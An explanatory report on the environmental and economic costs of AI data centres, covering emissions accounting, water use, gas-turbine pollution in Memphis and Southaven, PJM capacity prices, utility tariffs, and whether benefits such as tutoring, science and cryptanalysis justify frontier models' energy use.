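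Open-weight models reduce this dependence because several companies can host the same model and customers can keep a copy. But running them still depends on a few hardware suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Privacy rules can prevent an organisation from renting access to a model. European data protection law restricts sending personal data outside the EU, and many hospitals and public offices have stricter rules. According to Stoltz and colleagues, OpenAI may train on ordinary users' prompts unless they opt out, and it keeps deleted prompts for 30 days. Business customers' prompts are exempt from training unless the customer agrees, but the customer has to trust OpenAI to comply.

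An organisation with a simple job can avoid the problem by running the model itself. If the council's letters must not leave the building, it can run the 8-billion-parameter model on an office laptop. Each letter takes 8 trillion operations, so a laptop that performs a trillion a second would need eight seconds per letter and 22 hours for the year's post. But a hospital that wants the best available model to reason about complicated patient records needs either a provider that meets the rules or its own accelerators.

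Even a slow internet connection can carry a model's text answers. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, which takes a second over a mobile link of 50 kilobits a second. Having no connection is a much bigger problem, and it still affects more than two billion people. A model stored on a phone works offline, but downloading a 4 GB model over that slow link would take a week, so people would have to copy it from someone else. The phone also needs enough memory, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips pushed up smartphone memory prices in 2025.

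### Builders, deployers and users

Computing is a barrier for companies that want to build frontier models, and it may get higher. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Other builders could still have more computing than they do now. If the world total kept tripling every year, their 60% after two and a half years would be nearly twelve times as much computing as their 80% today. They could keep building specialised models, or models some months behind the best, but they would have little chance of taking the lead.

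Organisations that deploy models can host them or rent access, and the better option depends on how much they use them. Sixteen chips at $34,000 each, spread over five years, cost $109,000 a year, and their electricity adds about $30,000. About 15 engineers who used agents as heavily as Hausfather would spend as much on tokens. Including the rest of the servers and the staff to run them might raise the break-even point to about 30 engineers. Below that, hosting makes sense mainly for privacy or control.

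Computing costs do not prevent most individual users from asking ordinary questions. Heavy use of agents, however, currently costs more than most people in poor countries can afford. If prices keep falling as they have, many of these people should be able to afford this much use of today's agents in two or three years, though richer users will probably have moved on to better ones by then.

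## What does the electricity use do to the climate, water, local air and power bills?

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Ostrovsky, and their cooling takes a tiny share of any large country's water. But the effects on air, water supply and electricity prices are local, and some people who live near data centres, or share a grid with many of them, already have reason to complain.

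### Emissions now and in 2035

The IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, somewhat more than Britain emits now. That implies about 175 million tonnes today, or roughly 0.5% of the 38 billion tonnes the world emits from energy use.

Dividing 175 million tonnes of emissions by the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 gives about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour. AI-focused sites used roughly 140 TWh, so they caused about 50 million tonnes of emissions if their electricity was as clean as that of other data centres.

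The IEA's projection that data centres will cause 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 depends on electricity getting cleaner. At 360 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 950 TWh it expects them to use in 2030 would already cause about 340 million tonnes. The 2035 figure would still be only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions that year.

Data centres' electricity has been getting slightly dirtier. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65% of it comes from nonrenewable sources in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, because developers short of grid connections have turned to gas. The figure for the whole US grid is 57%. Fossil fuels generate a similar share of American electricity, so "nonrenewable" presumably excludes nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon dioxide.

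### Three ways to count the same electricity

Estimates of the emissions from a data centre's electricity use depend on which power stations are counted as supplying it. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions per kilowatt-hour of the grid where the data centre operates. Market-based accounting also credits the company for contracts to buy power from particular wind farms, solar farms or nuclear stations. A marginal estimate uses the emissions of whichever power station generates more to meet the extra demand.

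Hausfather's heavy use of coding agents, described in The Climate Brink, would take about 1.1 MWh of electricity a year. To estimate the emissions, he used the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are. The marginal rows below use round values typical of each kind of power station.

| Method | Grams per kWh | A year of heavy agent use |
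|---|---|---|
| Location-based, US average | 341 | about 370 kg |
| Market-based, with contracts for clean power covering 90% | 34 | about 37 kg |
| Marginal, efficient gas station | 400 | 440 kg |
| Marginal, small gas turbine | 550 | 605 kg |
| Marginal, coal station | 1,000 | 1,100 kg |
| Marginal, wind power that would otherwise go to waste | close to 0 | close to 0 |

Average emissions per unit of electricity are useful for dividing a grid's total emissions among its customers, but they are a poor guide to how much a new data centre adds. A mostly hydroelectric grid has a low average, but its dams may already be producing all they can, so a gas-fired power station would have to supply the new demand.

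The marginal figure is harder to estimate because it varies from hour to hour, and because a data centre that runs for 20 years also affects which power stations companies build and which old ones they keep open. Nobody can observe the grid that would have existed without the data centre, so long-run marginal figures come from models. A site that makes all its own power from gas avoids this problem, because its turbines' emissions are both the average and the marginal figure.

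Whether a lower market-based figure reflects a real cut in emissions depends on the company's power contracts. A contract that gets a new wind farm built lowers emissions. If the company instead buys the output of a dam that has run for 50 years, its reported footprint falls, but the dam generates no more power and other customers are left with the dirtier supply. A company can also buy enough solar power to match its yearly consumption and still use gas-fired power every night.

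Google's figure for a median Gemini text prompt, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, is market-based. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, says this is reasonable for a company that operates worldwide, but he would also like to see the location-based figure because critics can otherwise accuse Google of hiding emissions. At the US average emissions rate, the prompt's 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.08 grams, nearly three times as much. At that rate, ten such prompts a day would emit about 0.3 kg in a year.

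Hausfather estimates that his own AI use causes 150 to 730 kg of emissions a year. His central estimate is slightly more than the emissions from an electric clothes dryer and about half those from a return economy flight between San Francisco and New York. It is 8% of a typical American petrol car's emissions and 2% of the average American's footprint of about 18 tonnes. He therefore sees little point in feeling guilty about personal use and thinks cleaner electricity would achieve far more.

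The same arithmetic gives emissions of about 106,000 tonnes for Grok 4's final training run, assuming it used 310 GWh at the US average emissions per kWh. That is about what 23,000 petrol cars emit in a year, or 0.06% of all data centres' annual emissions. The real figure was probably higher, because xAI trained the model at a site that relied partly on gas turbines.

### Making the chips and buildings

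Manufacturing the equipment and constructing the data centre also cause emissions. If owners replace chips sooner, manufacturing causes more emissions for each year the chips are used.

Mytton points out that Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes a share of the emissions from making its hardware. That share must be less than 0.03 grams, while the electricity for a prompt would cause 0.08 grams of emissions on the average US grid.

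A rough calculation for a single accelerator also suggests that manufacturing causes a modest share of emissions. At the 1,279 watts per chip in the Grok 4 estimate, an H100 would use 56 MWh over five years, causing about 19 tonnes of emissions at the average US rate for electricity. If making the chip and its share of the server caused one tonne, manufacturing would account for 5% of the total. With electricity that was 90% cleaner, that share would rise to about a third. Companies that buy clean power therefore have more reason to keep chips longer, although new ones do more work per watt-hour.

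The buildings probably matter less. If a one-gigawatt site needs a million tonnes of concrete, at 0.13 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and 100,000 tonnes of steel, at 2 tonnes per tonne, its construction would emit about 330,000 tonnes. Running the site at full power for a year emits 3 million tonnes at the average carbon intensity of US electricity, so it would match the construction emissions in about 40 days. The quantities of concrete and steel are guesses, as is the one tonne assumed for the accelerator, but they would have to be far too low to change the order of importance.

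### Water at the data centre and the power station

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. The liquid that cools the metal plates on the chips stays in a closed loop, so the site loses very little of it. A site can avoid evaporation by using electric chillers and dry air coolers instead, but these use more electricity.

Google reports that the median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. That covers only water used at Google's own sites, not the cooling water used by power stations that make steam. Mytton notes that electricity generation accounts for most of a data centre's total water use.

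Water use also has two meanings. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part the site doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Some coal and nuclear stations pass river water through the plant once and return nearly all of it a few degrees warmer, so they withdraw a lot but consume little. Stations with cooling towers reuse their water, which reduces withdrawal but increases evaporation.

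The table adds typical water use at coal power stations to Google's on-site figure, which works out to about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. A coal station with cooling towers consumes roughly 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and one that takes in river water and returns it after a single pass withdraws around 100. The last column uses Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh for one of his prompts to an agent.

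| What the estimate counts | Median Gemini prompt | One prompt to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed at the data centre | 0.26 mL | 0.16 litres |
| The same, plus consumption at a coal station with cooling towers | 0.9 mL | 0.5 litres |
| The same, plus withdrawal by a coal station that uses river water once | 24 mL | 15 litres |

The bottom right figure is nearly 60,000 times the top left one. Comparing an agent with a chatbot accounts for a factor of about 600, and the remaining factor of about 90 comes only from which water use the estimate counts. A headline figure for litres per prompt is therefore of little use without both the task and the kind of water use. The example also assumes coal power, which uses a lot of water. Wind, solar and most small gas turbines need almost none, so generating power from gas on site can reduce water use even though it increases emissions.

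At Google's rate, a one-gigawatt site running all year would consume about 26 million litres of water a day. That is around 0.002% of the water the United States withdraws, but it equals what 87,000 Americans use at home. A city on a large river could supply it easily, but it would more than double demand in a dry town of 50,000 that depends on a shrinking aquifer.

Cooling towers evaporate the most water on hot days, which worsens the local problem because residents also use more water then and rivers may be low. A developer can reduce the strain by using treated wastewater or dry cooling. An estimate of total water use should also include the water that distant power stations evaporate, though this doesn't add to the town's shortage because it doesn't come from the town's supply.

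### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but nitrogen dioxide mostly harms people near the source. It forms when fuel burns hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to react, and it can aggravate asthma and other lung diseases.

xAI powered its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines that reportedly had no pollution controls. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed the surrounding air for TIME magazine. Ostrovsky reports that they found a spike in nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

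The turbines are a likely cause of the spike, given its timing and location and that they are a known source of the gas. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from changes in traffic, weather or output from other industry. Better evidence would come from comparing a neighbourhood's pollution on days when it was downwind of the turbines with days when it was upwind, and from checking whether pollution also rose in parts of the city too far from the turbines to be affected. Estimating the harm to health would also require knowing how much extra gas residents breathed and for how long.

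xAI is now in court over a different plant, a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies the Colossus 2 data centre. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging that they installed gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. According to the complaint, the plant had at least 27 turbines by April, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

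The NAACP says the turbines could emit an estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The usual threshold for requiring a new source to get the strictest kind of federal air permit is 250 tons a year. Catalytic equipment, which uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, can remove around 90% of them. That would cut the plant's emissions to about 170 tons a year.

xAI had some official support for going ahead. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the court was not bound by this view and that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, gives an account of the ruling). The NAACP wants the court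 to order pollution controls and is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

Eleven days earlier, Brown had also refused a request from the US Justice Department to end the case on constitutional grounds. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, notes that a win for the department could have limited private groups' right to enforce the act. The court hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and a ruling on Southaven wouldn't establish what caused the spike in Memphis. But the case makes it riskier for developers to count on avoiding a permit by leaving turbines on their trailers.

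### Why more demand can lower prices

Household electricity prices have to cover fuel and the fixed costs of power stations and lines. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 1 TWh. If the existing equipment can supply it, the charge for fixed costs falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment, the charge rises to 10.9 cents.

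American utilities seem to have been closer to the first case for most of the past decade. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Ostrovsky adds that between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centres.

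This is only a correlation, and companies may have built data centres in states where electricity was cheap and likely to stay so. To address this, EPRI's researchers looked for something that influenced where companies built data centres but had no other effect on recent electricity prices. They chose the length of highway in each state under the 1947 plan for the interstate network, because companies later laid fibre-optic cable along these roads and data centres need fast connections.

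Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 3.5%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024. The researchers estimate that this growth lowered prices by roughly 6%, although compounding 3.5% per doubling gives closer to 5%. They also found no sign that utilities had shifted costs from businesses to households.

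The highways are the weak point, because more roads also brought people and industry, which can spread the costs of a grid just as data centres do. The researchers adjusted for population and economic activity, but with so few states, a small error in that adjustment could matter. EPRI also gets most of its funding from utilities, which benefit from selling more power. Still, the result fits both the earlier correlation and a simple mechanism, and it is good evidence against the claim that data centres caused the general rise in American bills up to 2024.

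It is much weaker evidence about the present. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect may fade or reverse if new capacity is expensive, if utilities build for demand that never arrives, or if AI sites grow faster than the grid can. Some regions are already short of affordable capacity because turbines and transformers take years to arrive.

### Why prices rose in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest

PJM runs the largest US electricity market, which serves about 66 million people from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of the Midwest. Wholesale power there cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up 50% from $76.16 a year earlier, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor.

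Much of the effect of data centres on power bills comes through PJM's capacity auctions, in which PJM pays power stations to promise to be available when demand is highest. It forecasts that demand, accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted power station the price of the last offer accepted.

Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity and the last one costs $100. Customers pay that price for every unit, so the total is $10,000. New data centres raise the need to 105 units, and the last of these costs $150. The total is now $15,750. The data centres pay $750 of it, and everyone else pays $15,000 instead of $10,000 without using any more electricity.

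Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centres added $29.4 billion to the charges from the last four auctions, 46% of the total. Data centres pay part of this themselves. Monitoring Analytics also calculates that, without their effect on capacity charges, wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026, about $11 less than it did. For a household using 29 kWh a day, that difference comes to nearly $120 a year if its supplier passes on the full amount.

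This is a substantial sum, but it is less than a third of the $38 increase since the year before. Energy itself, as opposed to capacity, accounted for $23 of the increase. Much of that came in January, when energy averaged $155 per MWh, more than three times its spring level. The E&E News headline *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) is therefore misleading. By Ostrovsky's account, data centres contributed at most a quarter of that surge, which was for January to March.

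The true contribution of data centres could be larger than the monitor's figure, which leaves out any effect they have on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). They probably raise energy prices somewhat, because higher demand usually means running more expensive power stations.

It could also be smaller, because the forecasts include data centres that developers have not yet built. Data centres' expected peak demand rose from 7.9 gigawatts in the auction for 2025/26 to 21.5 gigawatts in the auction for 2028/29. In November 2026 the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

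In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, blame PJM more than the data centres for rising prices. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that the model's errors will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Texas offers some support for this view. It has also seen heavy demand from data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose only in line with the national average.

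The two explanations are compatible. Data centres raised the demand that PJM had to plan for, and its auction rules turned this into a much higher price for everyone. The $29.4 billion and the $12 billion probably overlap, so adding them or subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

PJM's price rise is also consistent with the fall in prices that EPRI found. EPRI studied retail prices across the country up to 2024, when many grids had capacity to spare. The monitor studied wholesale prices in one region in 2026, after spare capacity had become scarce. Virginia, which is in PJM and gets much of its power through it, shows how quickly a state can go from spare capacity to scarcity.

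### Special rates for large users

Utilities can protect other customers by charging data centres under a separate tariff, a set of prices and conditions that regulators approve. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counts 51 approved tariffs and service rules for large users and 26 more awaiting approval, across 36 states.

The main risk for a utility is building lines and substations for a data centre that then uses less power than promised or closes early. AEP Ohio's tariff requires a 12-year contract, including up to four years for the site's demand to build up. The customer must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) describes similar terms at Ameren Missouri, where customers can cut their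 reserved capacity by up to 20% but must pay a fee for larger cuts or for leaving early.

Suppose a data centre reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses only 500, and the charge is $10 per kilowatt a month. It would pay $60 million a year without a minimum and $102 million under the 85% rule, so other customers would not have to cover the $42 million difference.

Such terms are now common. A 2026 review by the Brattle Group and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory of 55 tariffs and similar frameworks found that minimum contract lengths and monthly charges for reserved capacity are well established, according to the American Public Power Association. Utilities are also increasingly asking for upfront payments and charging exit fees (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, covers the same research).

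These tariffs have gaps. A power line can last 40 years, so a 12-year contract may leave other customers paying for the line for most of that time. Protection also varies from place to place. When the federal energy regulator approved new rules for Duke Energy's large customers in October 2026, Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and said protections were inadequate across the country (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). In September 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit cost shifting, but analysts cited by Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing.

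A utility's tariff also can't do much about prices set in a regional auction. AEP Ohio can make a data centre pay for its own substation, but the data centre still raises the price of capacity for every customer in PJM. This may be the more important cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices …* (2026) compares this effect with the cost of strengthening the grid and finds that it affects household bills more.

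Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction. In the example with 105 units, the other customers would go back to paying $10,000, and the data centres would pay whatever their five extra units cost. That price could be very high while turbines are scarce, but AI companies can afford it more easily than households can.

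## Which benefits need a frontier model, and are they worth the energy?

Most of the ways AI saves energy rely on small models, so those savings do little to justify frontier data centres. The benefits that could justify frontier models' electricity use are mainly in programming, teaching and research. For someone who runs coding agents all day, the climate damage comes to about 20 cents a day, which the agents would offset by saving less than half a minute of paid work. The 20 cents doesn't include harm to people who live near the data centres.

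### Which models deliver which benefits

| Benefit | Usual kind of model | Need for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand and wind or solar output | Boosted trees, small neural networks | None |
| Detecting faults in grid equipment and machinery | Small models trained on sensor readings | None |
| Controlling heating, cooling and factory processes | Small predictive models | None |
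| Forecasting weather, predicting protein structures | Large specialised networks | None |
| Sorting text, answering simple questions | Older models or small LLMs | Rare |
| Tutoring | General LLMs | Unclear |
| Programming across many files | General LLMs working as agents | Common for hard tasks |
| New results in mathematics and cryptography | The best LLMs available | High, for some months |

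Fault detection shows why the first few rows need so little computing. An electrical transformer warms up under heavy load and on hot days. A small model trained on past readings can predict how warm it should be at any moment. If the real temperature stays several degrees above the prediction, the utility sends someone to inspect the transformer.

A building's heating and cooling system can use a similar model to choose settings. Suppose a controller uses 500 boosted trees of six levels to predict the indoor temperature. Every 15 minutes it tries 1,000 combinations of settings and picks the one that keeps the rooms comfortable with the least energy. Each prediction takes about 3,000 comparisons, so a year of predictions takes about 10¹¹. A laptop could do the whole year's comparisons in under two minutes, using a little over 1 Wh.

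The last row will change over time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so if only a frontier model can do a task this year, a cheaper model will probably be able to do it next year. The benefit of using a frontier model is therefore often getting the result sooner, which matters a great deal for a security flaw but very little for a school timetable.

### Weather forecasting

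Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes of weather at a time. A neural forecasting model learns from decades of past weather instead. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as the new starting point, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast.

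GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as a small LLM, and produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one Google AI chip. If the chip and its share of the server draw 500 watts, each forecast uses about 8 Wh. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using its own neural model for daily forecasts in February 2025. It says this model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its physics-based model.

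If the same ratio held for GraphCast, each forecast would save about 8 kWh. Training took around four weeks on 32 chips, which used 11 MWh if each chip drew the same 500 watts. About 1,300 forecasts would save that much energy, which would take less than a year at four forecasts a day.

Neural weather models still depend on physical ones. Both the weather records they learn from and the starting conditions for each new forecast combine observations with physical simulations. Forecasting centres therefore still need their supercomputers, and the total saving is smaller than a thousandfold.

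### The IEA's 13 exajoules

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh, or about 3.4 EJ, in 2030, so the potential saving is nearly four times as large.

The comparison somewhat favours AI. Data centres will probably use more electricity in 2035 than in 2030. Generating one unit of that electricity may also take two units of fuel, whereas much of the 13 EJ would be fuel that factories and vehicles burn directly.

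Some of the largest potential savings are in industry, where an article by IEA staff in the Italian journal RiEnergia estimates they could exceed Mexico's total energy consumption today. The article puts potential savings in transport at the energy used by 120 million cars. Better control of heating and cooling in buildings could save 300 TWh of electricity a year, according to Energy Digital's report on the IEA's 2025 study. In the electricity sector, the IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save up to $110 billion a year and free 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity. Where many projects are waiting to connect to the grid, that capacity has value beyond the energy saved.

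The IEA doesn't divide the 13 EJ by type of model, but Ostrovsky notes that many of the potential savings would come from traditional machine learning and that LLMs show more promise for speeding up scientific discovery. This fits the tasks involved, because adjusting a furnace or routing a lorry takes sensor data and a fast prediction and doesn't require an LLM.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh (1.7 EJ) in 2030. They would save as much energy as they use only if about an eighth of the 13 EJ of savings depended on them. The share that depends on them directly is probably well below that.

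LLMs could still help indirectly. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to adopting AI, and a coding agent could supply some of those skills. Suppose an engineer at a factory that uses 10 GWh a year spends ten days with an agent, connecting sensors and training a small model to control the machines. At 3 kWh a day, the agent uses 30 kWh. If the small model then cuts the factory's consumption by 1%, the factory saves 30 kWh in less than three hours. This could be the best energy argument for LLMs, but each factory needs only a short burst of computing, so this use can't account for data centres on the scale that companies are building.

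AI could also raise energy demand by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, which could cancel all of the 3% saving. Faster growth would benefit people in other ways, but the extra demand weakens any claim that AI will save as much energy as it uses.

### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

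LLMs don't account for all seven hours. The scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. LLMs mostly helped with coding, general analysis and writing, while specialised models made predictions and generated data. A biologist might use an LLM to write the program that feeds proteins into a structure-prediction model, and each would make the other more useful.

The figure is also self-reported, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Scientists spend substantial time checking AI's output, which uses up some of the time saved (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). AI has helped less in the laboratory, as Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25%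 said it had shrunk. If experiments take as long as before, saving time at a desk doesn't speed up discovery by the same amount.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), classified over half a million messages from 1,819 academics and similarly found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Smaller models can handle much of this work.

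### What students learn

The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone is stronger evidence because it measured test scores and assigned classrooms at random. It enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools (*Teaching with Gemini*, LearnLM Team, 2026). For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. The feature is meant to ask questions instead of giving answers. Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. An outside organisation set and marked the tests.

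Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling, which sounds more impressive than it is because students in poorer countries typically learn little in a year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* traces this kind of measure to a World Bank estimate that students gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Dividing 0.258 by those figures gives Google's range.

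The result has several limits:

- The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.
- Stronger students gained more. On the trial's own estimate, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.
- The other classrooms had no tablets or tutoring software, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of new equipment, or show whether a smaller model would have done as well.
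- Google helped to run the trial and paid for part of it.

Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) comes closer to isolating the LLM's effect. In this two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students used Khan Academy's exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gains were small and similar to those from the exercises without an AI tutor, and students seldom used Khanmigo.

How students use an LLM seems to matter more than how capable it is. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a smaller trial with 95 undergraduates. Students who followed a structured way of questioning the AI scored 0.86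 standard deviations higher than those with only lecture slides, while students who used the AI without guidance gained almost nothing.

The Sierra Leone trial used very little electricity. Its 871 students exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini, which must have written about half of them. Google's figure for a median prompt is 0.24 Wh, and an estimate for a very long answer is 3.9 Wh, so Gemini's replies took 14 to 220 kWh in total. Students worked in pairs, and if each pair's device drew ten watts for 15 hours, the devices used another 65 kWh. Whether schools like these can afford AI tutoring will depend on teachers' time, equipment and internet access.

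### A day of agents against an hour of work

In The Climate Brink, Hausfather estimates that a heavy user of coding agents uses 3 kWh of electricity a day, which causes about 1.02 kg of carbon dioxide emissions at the average US emission rate. The social cost of carbon is economists' estimate, in money, of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne. Estimates vary widely because they depend on how much weight people give to the distant future. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central figure in 2023 was $190 a tonne.

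The table shows how much working time the agents would have to save each day to offset the damage. It uses two values for an hour of work, $30 and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

| Social cost per tonne | Damage per day | Time at $30 an hour | Time at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5 cents | 6 seconds | 25 seconds |
| $200 | 20 cents | 25 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| $1,000 | $1.02 | 2 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

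At the top of Hausfather's range, 5.9 kWh, the damage at $200 a tonne would be 65 cents if all the power came from small gas turbines. Including a share of the energy for training could double or triple these figures, but they would still be small.

The price of the service matters far more. At Kimi K3's rates, Hausfather's tokens would cost about $26 a day, so the agents have to save 52 minutes of work a day, valued at $30 an hour, to be worth paying for. If they do, the benefit is also many times greater than the climate damage. A carbon tax of $200 a tonne would add less than 1% to the $26, which is too little to change how many agents people run, though it would have more effect on how companies generate the electricity.

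### How much electricity did the HAWK result take?

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

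Anthropic put the cost at about $100,000 but gave no figure for electricity. If Anthropic's prices at least cover the cost of running the model, that figure limits how much electricity the work could have used. Spent entirely on electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, $100,000 would buy about 1,670 MWh, but the price also has to cover chips and buildings. A one-gigawatt site that costs about $9.5 billion a year has to bring in about $1,090 for each megawatt-hour it uses. At that rate, $100,000 pays for at most 92 MWh, which is what nearly nine American homes use in a year. If Anthropic's prices covered only half its costs, the limit would be 184 MWh.

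Token counts suggest much less energy. A second project, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, also cost about $100,000 and took a billion output tokens. At 0.96 Wh per 1,000 tokens, generating them would take about 1 MWh. If the agents also reread their records as much as Hausfather's did, the total would be about 12 MWh. Prices give a similar result. Willison (2026) puts Couch's use of coding agents at $15 to $20 a day, and Couch estimates that it uses 1.3 kWh a day. At that rate, $100,000 corresponds to 6.5 to 8.7 MWh. This check isn't fully independent, because Couch used prices to divide energy among types of token. Mythos Preview may also be a much larger model.

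At the US average emissions rate and $200 a tonne, generating 92 MWh would cause about $6,300 of climate damage, and 12 MWh about $820. Finding the flaw before anyone adopted HAWK was surely worth more, because replacing a signature method in working products takes years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

This is one of the clearest cases of a benefit that needed a frontier model. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. But Anthropic chose to publish this success, and the average result per megawatt-hour would look worse if unsuccessful projects were counted too. Researchers also spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES attack and writing it up.

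### Does an LLM emit less than a person?

Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, compared an LLM with a person writing a 500-word page. They estimated that Llama 3 70B used 20 Wh and caused 15 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including a share for making the hardware. They assumed the person wrote 300 words an hour and so took 1.67 hours. For that time, they counted the average American's hourly emissions from electricity, based on 4.2 tonnes a year, which gave 800 grams. The person appeared to emit 53 times as much as the LLM.

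A person still has a home to heat and light when an LLM writes the page, so their footprint doesn't disappear. A 40-watt laptop running for 1.67 hours uses 67 Wh and causes about 26 grams of emissions at the rate Ren and colleagues used. Switching the laptop off and using the LLM would save 11 grams, not 785. If the writer spends the time on other work at the same laptop, total emissions rise by the LLM's 15 grams.

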